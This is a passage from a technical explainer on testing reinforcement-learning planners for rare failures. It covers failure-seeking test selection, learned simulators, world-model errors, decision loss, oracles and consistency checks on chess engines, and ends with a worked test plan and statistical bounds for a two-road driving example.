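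Looking for decisions where the options have similar values doesn't lead the tester to the jam either. In the jam, the planner values pushing on at +5 and waiting at −10, a gap of 15. It values the two roads at 9.995 and 8, a gap of only about 2. The tester needs some other way to reach the jam, and the value estimate becomes useful only after that run has finished, when the tester can compare +5 with the actual −5,000.

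### Spreading tests out and following low rewards

*Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) compares ways of choosing starting conditions for testing agents that almost never fail. The agents balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft, drive a weak car up a hill and make a humanoid robot walk. Each agent failed between 56 and 226 times in 100,000 random tests.

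Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, combines an even spread of tests with a human guess about which conditions are hard. For each new test, it picks a value in one dimension at a time, usually close to the value farthest from those already tried. If earlier tests used 0.3 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next value will usually be near 0, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, because the midpoint, 0.55, is 0.25 from its own. The method therefore tries extreme conditions first, such as a cart that starts off-centre and moving fast. For the car, where the hardest start is supposedly at rest in the valley, the testers rescale the conditions so that the middle comes first.

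The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions. MDPFuzz randomly changes earlier tests, favouring those that gave low rewards or reached unfamiliar states. QD searches for tests that produce varied behaviour and low rewards, and G-Model trains a network to generate tests.

| Method | Pole on a cart | Spacecraft | Car on a hill | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
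| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| QD | 1,617 | 567 | 656 | 1,789 |
| G-Model | 658 | 836 | over 96,000 | 4,008 |

Low rewards can guide a search for failures only if rewards fall gradually as the agent gets closer to failing. In the cart task, every successful run earns exactly 500, so rewards can't guide the search until it finds the first failure. In the spacecraft task, some harmless starting states earn low rewards and draw the search away from the failures. In the hill task, low rewards surround the failures, and MDPFuzz needed only 96 tests, although that count apparently excludes the 2,000 successful runs it needs beforehand.

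Prior Random Testing depends on a human's guess about where failures occur. The car's failures were some distance from the guessed spot, which slowed the method. On the humanoid, the method's lead over QD could be due to chance. Prior Random Testing also can't cover a large problem evenly, since trying just two values for each of the humanoid's 47 dimensions would mean testing about 140 trillion combinations.

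Lin and colleagues found that many failures form clusters, which lie in similar places for agents trained by different algorithms on the same task. One agent's failures are therefore a good starting point for testing another. Other failures are isolated points that only evenly spread tests are likely to find. A search that concentrates on failures it has already found can miss clusters too. Once QD finds a failing test, it keeps modifying that test, and it missed a separate group of failures in the cart task.

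An opponent trained against the planner, like the one that beat KataGo, responds to each of the planner's moves, so it can reach states that no choice of starting condition would produce. But a new opponent has to be trained for each planner, and it may keep repeating one successful attack.

### Learned simulators that propose tests

Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor goes straight from a starting condition to a probability of failure. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, instead train a network to imagine the whole run. It learns from the agent's training log, which already contains every observation, action and reward. Given a new starting condition $c$, the network predicts the agent's action, then the next state, and so on until the run ends. It imagines $K$ such runs and computes the score

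$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_t e_{k,t}\,\hat{y}_{k,t}$$

where $e_{k,t}$ is the probability that run $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat{y}_{k,t}$ is the predicted chance that such an ending is a failure. Suppose an imagined car has a 20% chance of stopping at a bend, where failure has probability 0.9, and otherwise reaches the finish, where failure has probability 0.05. Its score is $0.18 + 0.04 = 0.22$.

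Xu and colleagues tested this on parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright, and DonkeyCar, a driving task that uses camera images. They checked 50 starting conditions proposed by each method in the real simulator. With the best search method for each task, DreamTest found an average of 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in DonkeyCar. The best competing predictors found 11.2, 17.6 and 6.8, though the difference on the humanoid could be due to chance. Random testing found fewer than one failure each in parking and DonkeyCar, and at most four with the humanoid.

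An imagined run helps most when failure depends on what happens during the run. Xu and colleagues measured how well each method ranked failures ahead of successes, on a scale where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one gets a score equal to the failure rate. Without the imagined run, the score fell from 0.393 to 0.177 in DonkeyCar but only from 0.210 to 0.205 with the humanoid, whose starting pose largely determines whether it fails.

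Any search that starts from old failures may rely on outdated labels, because a training log records how the agent did at the time, and the finished agent may do better or worse. When Xu and colleagues reran the logged conditions, the result changed in 2% of parking cases, 8% of humanoid cases and 10% of DonkeyCar cases. These percentages understate the problem, because most of the logged runs were successes. The researchers' counts imply that about 60% of the recorded failures in parking and with the humanoid, and nearly 40% in DonkeyCar, succeeded when rerun. Some of those changes are probably due to chance within the runs.

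The second warning is that a search can return failures it was given. In DonkeyCar, one search made small changes to recorded failures and kept those with the highest scores. Of its 50 proposals, an average of 36.8 failed, but 33.0 of these were exact copies of failures in the log. Nearly all of the remaining 3.8 were the same kind of failure. Simply ranking 3,000 fresh tracks found 12.2 new failures of about five kinds. Counting total failures would therefore favor the first search, even though it found fewer new ones.

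DreamTest can be unreliable on states missing from its log. On parking spaces that were not in the log, its ranking score was 0.067, barely above the best competitor's 0.058. If no logged run kept going in a jam, the network has to extrapolate the result, as the driver's value function did. Its scores are also only a ranking, since an imagined car may continue past the point where the real one crashes, so each failure still needs a run in the real simulator to confirm it.

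### Errors in the planner's own model

Some planners search in a learned model instead of an exact simulator, so a tester can also look for states where that model predicts badly. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Where World Models Break*, for a task where an agent pushes a block to a goal. They listed 12,016 valid combinations of starting positions for the agent, block and goal. For each combination they tested, they compared the model's predictions with the simulator's results over eight runs and averaged the four largest errors.

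Their search uses the tested combinations to estimate the error of untested ones, and also tries changing one coordinate of the worst combinations found so far. With 64 tests, it found an error score above 1.60 in 54.7% of attempts. A search that used the same kind of estimation without the coordinate changes succeeded in 40.6%, but this difference could be due to chance. Random search succeeded in 10.9%.

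The worst of many noisy scores usually exaggerates the true error, for the same reason that the largest of several value estimates tends to be too high. Shi and colleagues therefore checked their findings on new runs. In a smaller set of combinations, the selected ones had an average error of 1.311, modestly higher than the 1.186 for the default start. In another set, small changes to the eight worst combinations gave an average error of 1.252, compared with 0.608 around middling combinations and 0.546 around random ones, so the large errors extend over whole regions. These figures don't measure how often such starts occur in use, because a valid start may be very unusual.

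Large prediction errors don't necessarily lead to worse decisions. Shi and colleagues compared two controllers that choose from similar sets of candidate plans, one using the model's predictions and the other the simulator. Progress is 1 if the block reaches the goal and negative if it ends farther away than it started. On four starts with high prediction error, average progress was 0.344 with the simulator and −0.100 with the model, a gap of about 0.44. The gap was 0.47 on four starts with middling error and 0.33 on four chosen at random. The model led to poor choices almost everywhere, and the starts with the largest prediction errors were not the ones where its choices were worst.

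### Bad results and wrong decisions

The cost of a decision is the difference between the best expected return from the state and the best that is still possible after the chosen action:

$$\text{loss}(s,a) = V^*(s) - Q^*(s,a)$$

In the jam, waiting has a loss of $-10 - (-10) = 0$, so a driver who waits gets a bad result without making a mistake. Pushing on has a loss of 4,990. If there is no room to wait, every jam ends in the accident, so no decision in the jam has any loss, and the mistake was taking the short road.

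A wrong decision can also lead to a good result. Suppose pushing on had a 90% chance of returning 10 and a 10% chance of returning −5,000. Its average return would be −491, but 90% of single tests would make it look better than waiting.

Hindsight can also make a tester see a mistake where there is none. A driver who meets a jam on the short road earns −10, and would have earned 8 on the long road. The short road is still the better choice, because it earns 9.98 on average when the driver waits. An oracle therefore has to compare the actions' average returns over many new runs from the same state, rather than replay one unlucky run with a different action.

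### Solvers, deeper search and better policies

An exact solver computes both terms of the loss, so it can prove a decision right or wrong, as in the chess endgames and Connect Four positions described earlier. The proof holds only for the rules the solver uses, and most problems are too large to solve exactly.

A much deeper search is easier to get, but unless it reaches the end of the run, it relies on the planner's own network and may repeat its errors. If the deeper search picks a different action, the planner's choice is a good candidate for a mistake, but not a proven one. Agreement between the two is even weaker evidence that the action is right, as KataGo's losses to the ring attack show.

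A second policy can also serve as an oracle. If it reliably does better than the planner from the same state, the planner must have made a mistake there or later in the run. The second policy doesn't have to be optimal, or even better than the planner in general. To narrow down where the mistake happened, the tester can let the second policy take over at each state of the failed run. The planner made a mistake at or after the last state from which the second policy succeeds. If the second policy fails too, the test is inconclusive, because a third policy might have succeeded.

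Lin and colleagues used this method to check whether success was possible from the starts where the tested agents failed. For the cart, spacecraft and car tasks, they published agents that succeed from those starts. For the humanoid, they report only that the hardest starts could be solved, and they infer that the others could be too.

A tester can sometimes show that an agent's failure was avoidable by comparing it with the agent's own success on a harder version of the task. Lin and colleagues cite work by Eniser and colleagues in which agents succeeded at a difficult task but failed at an easier one. If a car gets through a street with five obstacles but crashes after a tester removes one, the crash was avoidable because the car's earlier route is still open. This comparison works only if the change can't make anything harder. Removing an obstacle meets that condition as long as the other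 traffic doesn't react to the change.

### Consistency checks

A tester without any oracle can still check whether the planner's answers fit together. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, define such a check as a rule

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) \Rightarrow Q(y_1,\dots,y_n)$$

In a metamorphic relation, if the inputs $x$ are related by $P$, their true answers $y$ must be related by $Q$. For example, if two chess positions are mirror images with no pawns and no castling rights, their true values must be equal. If the program gives them different values, at least one is wrong, but the check can't show which.

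The check is also one of the few ways to put a lower limit on value error without knowing any true values. If the estimates for two equivalent positions differ by $D$, at least one of them must differ from their shared true value by $D/2$ or more.

Fluri and colleagues applied four checks to Leela Chess Zero, which searched 400 positions per evaluation. They rotated or reflected the board, swapped the two sides' pieces, played the only legal move, or played the move Leela recommended. The last two should leave the value nearly unchanged. Values run from −1 to 1, and the table gives the share of positions where the values before and after the change differed by more than each amount.

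| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Sides swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The 0.09% in the first row is about 180 positions in which at least one value was wrong by more than 0.25. That row used artificial positions without pawns, which are rare in master games, while the others used positions from a game database. Rarity may partly explain why the rows differ, but the first row also uses the largest difference among several versions of each position, which makes large differences more likely.

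Some violations expose bad moves. In one position from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move and gave Black a 68% chance of winning. After the move, its estimate fell to 0%, and the move was a blunder that allowed a mating attack. Other violations are harmless, because two different values for the same position can still lead to the same correct move.

Fluri and colleagues found up to nine times as many inconsistent positions with a genetic algorithm as with random sampling. Giving Leela eight times as much search cut consistency violations by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the size of the violation. If that trend continued, cutting them by a factor of 100 would take between 160 and 6,100 times as much search.

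Gross and colleagues describe consistency rules as necessary but not sufficient for correctness, so a planner that passes every check can still be wrong. If a network assigns a value of +5 to pushing on in both a jam and its mirror image, the two values are consistent, but both are wrong by 5,005. Consistency checks are therefore weakest against systematic errors.

The rule also has to be true. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), Hu, Cao and colleagues test six language models on chess positions and their mirror images, but 349 of their 500 mirrored pairs began with castling rights that the mirror image can't keep. They kept a pair only if a conventional chess engine gave both versions similar values, so for those 349 pairs, a difference between a model's two answers suggests an error but doesn't prove one.

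Their results also show that an average can hide failures. When they rotated the board, no model gave the original and rotated positions similar values (within the equivalent of three pawns) in more than 10.6% of the 500 pairs. In many other cases, the model wrongly classified the rotated position as illegal and gave no value. The average difference covered only the pairs with two ordinary values, which left as few as 32 of the 500 for one model. A test report therefore needs to include the number of states the oracle could not assess.

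Hu and colleagues also describe how results for the chess engine Stockfish changed with search depth. Méndez and colleagues found violations of every rule they tested on more than 40,000 positions. Martin and colleagues reproduced the violations at the original depth but found the engine much more consistent when it searched deeper. A consistency result therefore applies only to the amount of search used in the test.

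### A test plan for the two-road planner

Suppose jams now vary in length, weather and number of lanes, so "the jam" is a set of states. In all of them, waiting still gives −10 and pushing on gives −5,000. The planner takes the short road and pushes on. The tester has an accurate simulator that can start a trip from any state.

The ordinary test runs the planner on 3,000 trips from home. The planner chooses its own road, and jams occur at their natural rate of one in 1,000 trips. This measures everyday performance, but there is a 5% chance that the test will include no jams.

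The tester then starts 1,000 trips in the rare states, using jams drawn at random from the natural mix of lengths, weather and lanes. This tests what the planner decides in a jam, even if the planner would normally avoid the short road. Another 200 trips start in jams chosen by a search, which spreads its tests across unusual combinations and then makes small changes to any that fail. The search also reruns old failures with the current planner and doesn't count exact copies as new.

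The oracle saves the state at each jam and simulates both actions to the end of the trip. The results are exact because there are only two actions and the trip ends after either one. A decision is wrong if the other action would have earned more. For the choice of road, the oracle combines the simulated results with the known chance of a jam, which gives 9.98 for taking the short road and waiting if it is jammed, and 8 for taking the long road. The tester also records the planner's estimate for each action so the report can include value errors.

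Suppose the developers correct the planner and the tester repeats the plan with newly drawn jams. The table shows the original planner's expected result and one possible result for the corrected planner.

| Test | What the tester reports | Original planner | Corrected planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 ordinary trips | Average return, jams met, accidents | About 3 accidents | 3 jams, no accidents |
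| 1,000 random jams | Share of wrong decisions, value errors | All wrong | None wrong |
| 200 searched jams | Distinct kinds of failure, but no rate | All wrong | 3 wrong, all in tunnels |

Combining the three rows would give a meaningless failure rate, because the tester chose how many jams to include. Only the random jams can be used to estimate the failure rate in jams. With no mistakes in 1,000 random jams, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 0.3% at 95% confidence. If one trip in 1,000 includes a jam, wrong decisions in jams affect at most about three trips in a million. Showing the same limit with ordinary trips alone would take about a million trips without an accident.

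The same result also applies if roadworks make the jam rate one in twenty, as long as the mix of jams stays the same. If the planner always waited, the short road would be worth 9. Mistakes in 0.3% of jams would lower this value by at most $0.05 \times 0.003 \times 4{,}990$, or about 0.75, so the short road is still worth at least 8.25, more than the long one. With only 500 random jams, the limit would be 0.6% and the short road might be worth as little as 7.5.

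The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that in this simulator the planner makes the wrong choice in at most 0.3% of jams from the stated mix. The tester can also report that the planner pushes on in some tunnels. The result doesn't cover floods, which weren't in the test plan, or an opponent who can steer the driver into a tunnel. If the developers train the planner on the three tunnel jams, the claim doesn't apply to the new version, and the tester has to draw another 1,000 jams.
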